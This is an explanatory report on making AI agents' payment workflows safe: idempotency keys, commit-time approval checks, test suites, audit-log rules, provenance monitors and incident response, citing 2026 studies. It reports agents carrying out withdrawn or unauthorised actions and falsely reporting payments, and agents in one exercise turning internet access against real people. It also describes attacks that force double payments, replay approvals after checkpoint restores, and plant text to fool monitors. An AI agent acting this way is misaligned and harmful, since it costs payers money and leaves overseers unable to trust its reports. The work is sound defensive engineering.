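The service has to store the key before the first request, or a crash could erase it. The bank should refuse a request that reuses a key with a different amount or payee. Keys also expire. Resend, an email-sending service, documents that it keeps them for 24 hours, so a retry after a weekend could send a second copy of the email.

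### Measured duplicates in UndoBench

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested this kind of failure on 12 simulated business workflows. They ran each trial once normally and once with a fault in which the outside service made the change but the agent received an error. The main study used two small open-weight models:

| Workflow | Trials with duplicates, plain retry | Trials with duplicates, keys sent |
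|---|---|---|
| Wire transfer | 35.0% | 0% |
| Subscription renewal | 60.0% | 0% |
| All 12 workflows | 53.3% | 45.4% |

The overall improvement was small because only three of the 12 services checked the keys. Three more avoided duplicates for other reasons, such as a database rule against creating the same record twice. The other six had no protection, and in five of them a retry caused a duplicate in every trial.

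Larger commercial models did no better. With plain retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash caused duplicates in 65.6% of trials and GLM-5.2 in 51.3%. The researchers then made all 12 services check keys, and the duplicates disappeared. Among trials where these models could do the task normally, the share that recovered correctly rose from 33.2% to 97.2%. Most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses.

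The right recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. If it happened before the outside service changed anything, a plain retry caused no duplicates among trials where the model could do the task. If it interrupted a change partway through, keys didn't help in any of the four workflows tested, because a key protects one call and these tasks needed the results of several steps to be consistent. Checking the current state before retrying worked in one of the four. In the others, the check couldn't detect the partial change or the agent had no suitable way to repair it.

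The researchers inserted the faults themselves, so these rates don't measure how often a company's payments would go out twice. With only 12 workflows, the averages also depend heavily on which services the benchmark includes.

### Why the model shouldn't create the key

An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the retry uses the same key. Ordinary software can save a request and send it again unchanged, but an agent may write a new request with a new key.

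*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B. Claude Code can save a checkpoint and return to it later. After the agent made a transfer, the researchers restored a checkpoint from just before it. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. The bank checked for repeated transaction numbers but missed the duplicate payments because the agent generated a new number after each restore. A dishonest payee could cause a double payment deliberately by running a tool that the agent uses after paying, such as a receipt service, and making that tool crash the agent.

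Asking the model to preserve the key doesn't seem reliable either. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write short programs containing several actions. When a program fails halfway, the agent often rewrites it and repeats actions that had already succeeded. An estimated 24.6% of such recoveries left harm behind (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%), mostly in a simulated shopping application. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an earlier effect. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, requiring the model to supply identifiers made no detectable difference, because the model gave repeated actions new identifiers.

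Software could instead calculate the key from the payee and amount. Trofimov and Novikov found that such keys would have matched every harmful action in only 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. The keys would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases, since two identical requests can both be legitimate. If a supplier sends two separate invoices for 700 units, the company has to pay both.

The harness should therefore create the key from the approval identifier before the workflow pauses. If the approval covers one exact payment, that payment keeps the same key however often the agent rewrites the request. A standing approval for rent needs a separate key for each month.

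Restoring a checkpoint can also make a used approval valid again, as it did in five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent used a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data and, after a restore, used it again to delete another customer's. The reuse worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but not when the server also kept a list of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues propose software called ACRFence that would record every irreversible action and compare new calls with that record after a restore. It would return the old result for an equivalent call and block a different one until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They haven't built it, and it would rely on a language model to make the comparison.

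### When the first attempt arrives late

The first attempt at a request can still take effect after a retry has succeeded. Suppose a request to save a supplier's bank account is delayed in the network. The retry succeeds, and a clerk later replaces that account with a new one. If the delayed request then arrives, it restores the old account, and the next payment goes to the wrong place.

*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) reproduces this kind of fault in real software. MCP tools can carry an idempotentHint label, which suggests that repeating a call does no further harm. But the label doesn't indicate whether an earlier attempt could overwrite later work. Li's prototype uses a hand-written description of each tool to identify which delayed attempts could do so. It then allows the next action, waits for the old attempt, or reports that the outcome is uncertain.

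In tests where the original reply never arrived, the prototype completed six of nine workflows without damage. Always retrying completed all nine but damaged three, and always waiting for the original reply completed none. Li chose the cases to show particular conflicts, so these results are not failure rates for ordinary tools. For bank details, a version check on each write would also reject the late request.

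### The commit procedure

The use-time check described earlier ends by marking the approval as used and releasing the payment in one step. The payments company can't do this literally, because the approval is in its own database and the money is at the bank. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, handles this with an outbox, a stored list of instructions waiting to go out. For a payment, the procedure could work like this:

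1. Look up the payment's key. If the service has already decided on this payment, return the recorded result or continue with the unfinished payment.
2. Compare the payment with its approval record, then check the current policy and conditions, such as whether the invoice is still unpaid and the reserve would remain.
3. Mark the approval as used, reserve the money and put the payment in the outbox with its key.
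4. Send the payment to the bank with the key.
5. Record the outcome as paid, refused or unknown.

Steps 2 and 3 form a single database transaction, so either all their changes take effect or none do. The service can then recover from a crash at any point:

| When the service crashes | What it finds on restart | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 3 is complete | An unused approval and no payment in the outbox | Starts again |
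| After step 3, before the bank pays | A payment in the outbox with no result | Sends it with the same key |
| After the bank pays, before step 5 | A payment in the outbox with no result | Sends it with the same key and gets the saved result |

The records are the same in the last two cases, so the service can't determine whether the bank has paid. Sending the payment again with the same key is correct in both cases.

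If a condition has changed by step 2, Salas has the agent start again from current information. The old approval shouldn't carry over to the new attempt. *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, a 2026 paper on agents that edit shared records, likewise requires a new authorisation against the current versions. But once the payment is in the outbox, a later policy change doesn't stop it automatically. This gap lasts until the service sends the payment, which usually takes much less time than the manager's delay.

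*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that the workflow passed through the required approval gate. Only the component that performs this check holds the credential for the external action. The evidence comes from synthetic plans and reconstructions of 271,035 recorded runs, so it doesn't show how the design handles a live payment.

### One complete approval

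Checking each condition separately can still allow a payment that no active approval covers. Suppose a manager approves version 7 of an invoice. The supplier then changes the invoice to version 8, and the manager approves that too but later withdraws the second approval. A check for any active approval would pass because of the version 7 approval, and a separate check for any approval of the current version would pass because of the version 8 approval, even though it was withdrawn.

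In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) requires a single approval to meet every condition when the action occurs. His software, CommitGate, selects such an approval, and the service that performs the action confirms the approval in the same step. He found that LangChain's approval feature (version 1.4.4) and the OpenHands coding agent's software kit (version 1.47.0) did not reread the approval or outside facts before running an approved call.

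Leaving this check to the model works poorly. In simulated tasks, someone withdrew an approval or changed a fact it depended on while the agent was working. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 trials, and Google's Gemma 4 31B did so in 34. With notice, the counts fell to 1 and 10. A notice therefore helps, but the service itself still has to refuse the action.

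If approvals and payments are in separate systems, CommitGate can use a reservation that expires and works only once. This leaves a short period in which the manager's withdrawal of approval has no effect. If a reservation lasts 30 seconds and each system's clock is accurate to within one second, the payment could go out up to 32 seconds after the reservation was issued.

### AID-Guard and unknown outcomes

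*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) mainly addresses recovery after a lost reply, which CommitGate does not cover. Its software also rechecks the exact request and current conditions before the action. If the outcome is then unknown, the software keeps the approval marked as used and the allowance reserved. It permits a replacement only after establishing that the first attempt had no effect and cannot take effect later.

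The bank may report no payment while the first request is still on its way, so looking up the payment doesn't establish that a replacement is safe. If the service sends a replacement with a new key, both requests could go through. The bank therefore has to cancel the first request permanently and confirm that it made no payment before cancelling. The replacement then uses the original reservation, so one approval still allows only one payment.

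| Design | Check before the action | If the outcome is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AID-Guard | The exact request, its approval and the outside service's current state | Keeps the reservation and allows one replacement after a confirmed cancellation |
| CommitGate | One approval that meets every current condition | Outside its scope |
| Salas's design | Current policy, facts, task and software versions | Uses the same key to recover the result, or sends the case for reconciliation |

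Tong and colleagues tested AID-Guard's approach in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. In each of 30 trials, they cancelled an unfinished payment, confirmed that Stripe refused to complete it later, and made one replacement. In another 30, requests to complete and cancel a payment overlapped. The cancellation succeeded every time, so these trials didn't cover the case where the payment completes first. They found no duplicates in any of these trials, in 10 recoveries from a crash, or in 10 trials with Resend.

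In the prototype, the protection slowed agents down and reduced the number of tasks they completed. A normal action took a median of 6.8 seconds, up from 2.9 without AID-Guard. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, completions fell from 41 to 20 out of 48 with one model and from 42 to 25 with another, mainly because the agents' calls didn't exactly match the approved ones. In a later run that allowed up to three calls of an approved type, agents completed more tasks and no attacks succeeded. Four extra seconds matter little for a payment that waited ten minutes for the manager, but blocking half of legitimate work would make the agent hard to use.

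CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average in its performance tests, though it did less and ran in a different set-up. Santos-Grueiro also found that services were equally safe when they performed the same checks themselves. A company could therefore build the approval checks into its payment service and take only the recovery rules from AID-Guard.

If the bank supports neither keys nor a reliable way to cancel, no design can guarantee both that an approved payment goes out and that it goes out only once. AID-Guard marks the payment as uncertain and doesn't retry it. The payments company should do the same for invoice 882, keep the 700 units reserved, and have someone confirm with the bank whether the payment went through. The company can reasonably retry a reminder email to a supplier, because a second copy does little harm.

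## Testing the workflow and detecting failures in its records

A workflow that blocks a changed payment may later accept it because someone has upgraded the harness, connected a new tool or edited a policy. The payments company therefore needs a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that it reruns after every such change. It also has to search its live records for failures, since the tests cover only those that somebody thought of.

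### A stand-in for the bank

The test system should use the same harness, approval store and payment service as the live one and replace only the bank. The stand-in for the bank, like Kumar's payment tool, only records the payee, amount and account of every call in a ledger. The test system should have no live credentials or internet access, because the agents in AISI's exercise used their internet access against real people and organisations.

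Kumar also lists a minimum suite for approvals. The table adapts it to the payments company and adds the last two tests:

| Test | What the tester sets up | What the ledger should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Approved payment | The manager approves 20 units to a supplier | One payment of 20 units to that supplier |
| Rejected payment | She rejects the same payment | Nothing |
| No decision | The agent requests 2,000 units, and nobody answers | Nothing |
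| Changed payment | Someone changes one field after she approves | No changed payment |
| Hidden field | The request has a second payee that her screen leaves out | Nothing |
| Wrong person, session or task | Another employee's session presents her approval | Nothing |
| Used, expired or withdrawn approval | The agent presents the approval again or too late | No further payment |
| Lost reply | The stand-in records the payment but doesn't answer, and the service retries | One payment |
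| Concurrent writes | Two agents read a balance of 1,000, then each tries to pay 700 | One payment of 700 |

Kumar recommends testing changed payments by altering one field at a time, through every supported way of changing a request after review. If five fields affect a payment and each can be changed in four ways, the company needs 20 tests.

Each refusal test also needs a matching test in which the tester removes the fault and the same payment goes through. Otherwise, a broken payment service that refuses everything would pass the refusal tests.

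The concurrency test also needs controlled timing. If the two agents start at random moments, one will usually finish before the other reads the balance, and the test will pass even if the workflow has the fault. Zheng and colleagues measured failure rates of up to 0.2% for a second check under random timing. At that rate, 100 random runs would have an 18% chance of exposing the fault. The tester should pause each agent after it has read the balance, then release both together.

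### Judging by the ledger

The tester should use only the ledger to judge whether a test passes. The agent's final message may report a payment that never happened, and a success code may show only that the service accepted a request. The tester should read every ledger entry, not just the closing balance, because the balance will still be correct if a payment goes through despite being rejected and someone refunds it a minute later.

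A language model is a poor substitute for this check. When Deng and colleagues had AI models rate the severity of problems, the models' agreement was only 0.35 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers relied on recorded effects for their main results.

After a failure, the first point where the records differ from the manager's decision suggests what to repair. If she approved a payment and the agent never proposed the call, the problem is probably in the model or its context. If the agent proposed the call but it never reached the payment tool, the harness lost it. If a payment followed a rejection, some step acted without checking her answer. Deng and colleagues wrote a program to apply this procedure, and it correctly sorted 120 planted faults and 20 clean cases. They wrote both the cases and the rules, so this confirms that the program works but not that real faults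 are as easy to sort.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company tests 100 rejected payments and none goes out. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of rates that fit a result, gives an upper bound. For zero failures in n independent runs, the top of the 95% interval is

upper bound = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95%.

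| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

Deng and colleagues tested three models, none of which carried out any of 100 rejected actions, and give an upper bound of 3.7% on each model's failure rate. At that rate, a workflow that handles 40 payments a day would have about three failures every two days.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. The company could reach 380 runs by testing 10 payments 38 times each, but if each payment always passes or always fails, the repeats add no information and the upper bound is 28%, the same as for 10 runs. A real agent's responses vary, so repeats add some information, though less than new payments would. Repeats are also needed to find out whether a case's result is stable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and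 colleagues, 2026) recommends more repeats where results vary or mistakes are costly.

The bound applies only to payments like the ones in the test, but an attacker will look for the one kind of payment that fails, however rare. For ordinary code, such as the digest comparison, testing 20 different changes once each is more useful than testing one change 380 times.

A test result also applies only to one configuration of model, harness, tools and credentials, and changing any of these may invalidate it. Hsu and colleagues propose setting the minimum passing results before the runs start and letting one critical failure block approval of the agent, however good its average is. For payments, a single unapproved transfer should count as critical.

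### The fields that connect a payment to its approval

Many agent logs don't record approvals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) couldn't evaluate rules about approvals in any of 1,545 recorded runs from attack benchmarks, and the logs also had no timestamps. According to Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the remaining rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because they could only treat certain types of action as risky. Better logging can fix this. The τ-bench benchmark requires agents to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and its 1,980 recorded runs would support rules about approvals.

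The payments company needs at least these fields:

| Record | Fields | Component that writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Request identifier, task, requester, agent, session, exact call, sources the agent had read | Harness |
| Approval | Approval identifier, digest, approver, permitted agent, decision, expiry, what the screen showed | Approval store |
| Data | Identifier and version of each record read or changed | Database |
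| Effect | Approval identifier, digest of the call that ran, idempotency key, result | Payment service |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, harness, policy and tools | Harness |

Every entry also needs a timestamp. Surapani and colleagues propose recording the whole chain of delegation at each call, because the final token doesn't show how the agent got its authority. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests counting how often the agent's plan has changed since the user approved it, so that an investigator can find calls that relied on an old approval after the plan had changed.

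The agent should not write any of these entries. The harness also shouldn't take a source label from the text a tool returns, because that text can contain a false label. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line caused a simple source check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

Storing the fields separately makes the records much easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) searched the log of an invented incident for a particular policy check. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry. Their recorder saves the action the model proposed but not its reasoning, which varies between model versions and may contain private information.

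### Six rules and one morning's payments

With these fields, ordinary code can check every payment against its approval. In this invented log, all the approvals name the payments agent, the digests are shortened to three characters, and each payment raises the account record's version by one:

| Payment | Time | Approval | Requester, approver | Agent | Digest approved, run | Version read, current |
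|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 09:02 | A-501 | Clerk, manager | Payments | 7c1, 7c1 | 30, 30 |
| P2 | 09:15 | None | Unknown | Unknown | None, b20 | 31, 31 |
| P3 | 09:31 | A-502 | Clerk, manager | Payments | e44, 91d | 32, 32 |
| P4 | 09:40 | A-501 | Clerk, manager | Payments | 7c1, 7c1 | 33, 33 |
| P5 | 10:05 | A-503 | Manager, manager | Payments | 2fa, 2fa | 34, 34 |
| P6 | 10:20 | A-504 | Clerk, manager | Refunds | c08, c08 | 35, 35 |
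| P7 | 10:21 | A-505 | Clerk, manager | Payments | 5d3, 5d3 | 35, 36 |

Six rules find a problem with every payment except P1:

| Rule | Payment it flags |
|---|---|
| A payment has no accepted approval | P2 |
| The digest of the payment differs from the approved one | P3 |
| Two payments use the same single-use approval | P4 |
| The requester and the approver are the same person | P5 |
| The agent isn't the one named in the approval | P6 |
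| The payment relied on an old version of the account record | P7 |

P4 looks correct on its own, and the fault is visible only when P4 is compared with its earlier duplicate. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives four examples of this kind, including an agent that may make at most two transfers and a refund that must follow a policy check. A guard that examined each call separately missed all four, while one that kept a history caught them. The researchers built the examples to make this point, so they don't show how often such faults occur.

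P2 came from a script that bypassed the payment service, so the company's log has no entry for it and the row comes from the bank's statement. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes checking that every change in the world matches a record of an approved action, and that every such record matches a change. The second check would catch a false log entry for a payment that never went out. The proposed method compares the state before and after a run, so it could miss a change that someone reversed in between. A bank statement avoids this problem because it lists each transaction.

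An alert doesn't prove an attack. P7 is probably a race between two non-malicious agents, and P6 may be a sensible handover that nobody issued a new approval for.

The rule against self-approval can also miss cases because it compares accounts rather than people. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studied approvals of code changes at a fintech startup. One engineer described a review in which an agent read the change and the engineer checked the agent's findings before making a decision, but the platform recorded only the approval. If an agent could use the manager's account to approve the clerk's payments, the log would show two different people. The company should therefore also record how the approver logged in.

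### Testing the Cumulative Consent Ledger's monitor

The six rules wouldn't flag an email that sends an approved auditor the raw invoice rows the user wanted to withhold. Detecting that requires a monitor that tracks where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their Cumulative Consent Ledger separately from the approval screen they had tried on volunteers.

When an agent creates a file, the monitor links it to everything the agent used to make it, even if only part of a source ended up in the file. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the result with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if evidence is missing, "unknown".

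On 120 checkpoints where the next action would break a restriction, the monitor raised 107 alerts (89.2%), missed seven violations and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless checkpoints, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in the action itself and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. The 120 violations were five scripted variants of each of 24 attacks, so they were not 120 independent tests.

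The researchers then set the monitor to block violations and unknowns, and tested it on agents running two small models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the number of attack runs with an unsafe effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 (43.3% to 5.0%). With Qwen3-8B, it fell from 58 to 7. Blocking also caused each agent to complete four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

Removing parts of the monitor showed which ones mattered. These results are for the Llama agent:

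| Monitor | Violations caught that depended on earlier steps, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 | Unsafe effects, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| Without links between files | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| Without a record of earlier steps | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Complete, against attacks adapted to it | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Complete, with some events missing from the log | 51 | 8 | 8 |

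A general warning about sensitive actions is a poor replacement for the user's own restriction, since removing the restriction more than halved detection and tripled false alerts. In the last row, few unsafe effects got through, but only because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't judge, and the agent completed just 76.7% of harmless tasks.

False alerts would also outnumber correct ones in ordinary use. If 10 of 1,000 actions broke a restriction and the test's rates still applied, the monitor would raise about 9 correct alerts and 41 false ones. That is tolerable if a person can clear each alert quickly.

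### Measuring the reviewers

A company that relies on its manager to catch bad payments should measure how often she catches them. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many of 496 deployment policies would meet their reliability targets under different assumptions about human reviewers. With the same data on the agents, 318 policies qualified if reviewers were assumed to be right 80% of the time, and 469 qualified at 90%.

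Decision time is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A two-second approval of an unfamiliar payment is suspicious, but a slow approval doesn't show that anyone studied the payment. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, yet the reviews took longer. The researchers suggest that a growing backlog may explain the longer review times.

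Sometimes no person made the decision. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a code change that the coding agent Devin proposed, then closed for inactivity after 209.8 hours without any human comment. The payments company should record when the manager opens and answers each request, and whether a person or a timer closed it.

A low rejection rate may also mean either that the agent is careful or that the reviewer is careless. Planted requests can help distinguish these cases. Hsu and colleagues recommend occasionally giving reviewers a proposal with a serious mistake and blocking it before it takes effect. The payments company could plant an invoice with the wrong account number among the week's 200 requests. The payment service would keep a list of planted requests, hidden from both the manager and the agent, and refuse them even if she approved them. The company should first test this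 refusal against the stand-in bank.

Planting one mistake a week gives only a rough estimate of the manager's catch rate after ten weeks. If she catches 8 of 10, the 95% Wilson interval for her true rate runs from 49% to 94%. Combining several reviewers' results to test whether the approval step works is more useful than ranking individuals. If reviewers routinely approve without checking, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate. The company could then lower payment limits or send fewer requests for review.

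### What the records miss

Even a complete log of tool calls leaves out much of what goes wrong inside a harness. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults of six kinds in 120 runs and compared them with 120 clean runs:

| Log | Faults detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard software tracing (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full records | 98.3% | 0% |

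The full records also cover what the harness does between tool calls, such as writing to memory, restoring a saved state and shortening a long conversation. A study that Shah and Kathrotia cite found that programs for shortening conversations kept, on average, only 17% of users' restrictions. If the restriction "totals only" is lost this way, a log of tool calls will show the agent emailing invoice rows but not why. The researchers chose the faults and designed the records to capture them, so 98.3% is probably higher than a company would see in live use.

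A log omits any action that bypasses the software writing it, which is why the bank's statement matters as a separate record. An attacker who takes over the machine can also edit old entries or write false new ones. A hash chain reveals edits because each entry includes a digest of the one before it, so changing an entry breaks its link to the next. The last entry has no successor, and a simple chain missed changes to it in tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, who closed this gap by storing a combined digest for each batch of entries.

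A hash chain can't ensure that entries written after the takeover are true. It also can't recover entries the attacker has deleted, so the company needs a copy of the records on another machine that the agent can't reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues also publish digests on a blockchain, but consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits.

### After an alert

Suppose the rules flag P3, the payment whose digest doesn't match its approval. The company should act in this order:

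1. Pause the payment service's outbox. Stopping only the agent would leave queued payments, retries and subagents running.
2. Revoke the tokens of the agent and its subagents, along with its standing approvals and any unused approvals from the same session. Replace every credential the agent could have read.
3. Copy the logs, approval records, saved runs, agent memory, current context and software versions to another machine. Do this before anyone restarts the agent or restores a checkpoint, since either can erase evidence.
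4. Ask the bank to recall the payment, and keep the money reserved for any payment whose outcome is unknown.

The copying can start while someone else revokes the tokens, but it shouldn't delay the pause. The investigator then looks for other payments that share P3's session, approval route or source email. The investigator should also check pending approvals, because whoever changed P3 may have changed them too.

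If the alert is for P2, the urgent task is to find the copy of the bank credential that the script used. If it is for P7, the company should pause both agents' payments and use the bank's statement to correct the balance before another agent relies on it. Revoking credentials would achieve little in that case.

Restoring the agent's files may not make it safe again, because its memory can still contain the hostile text and the server running the model may have kept a processed copy of the conversation. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such a copy changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even after the text had been deleted from the request. Starting a new session with a cleared cache avoids this. The company should also look for accounts and files the agent created, which other agents could find and use.

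Before restarting the outbox, the company should add a test that reproduces the failure. The repaired service has to refuse the changed payment and still make the one the manager approved.
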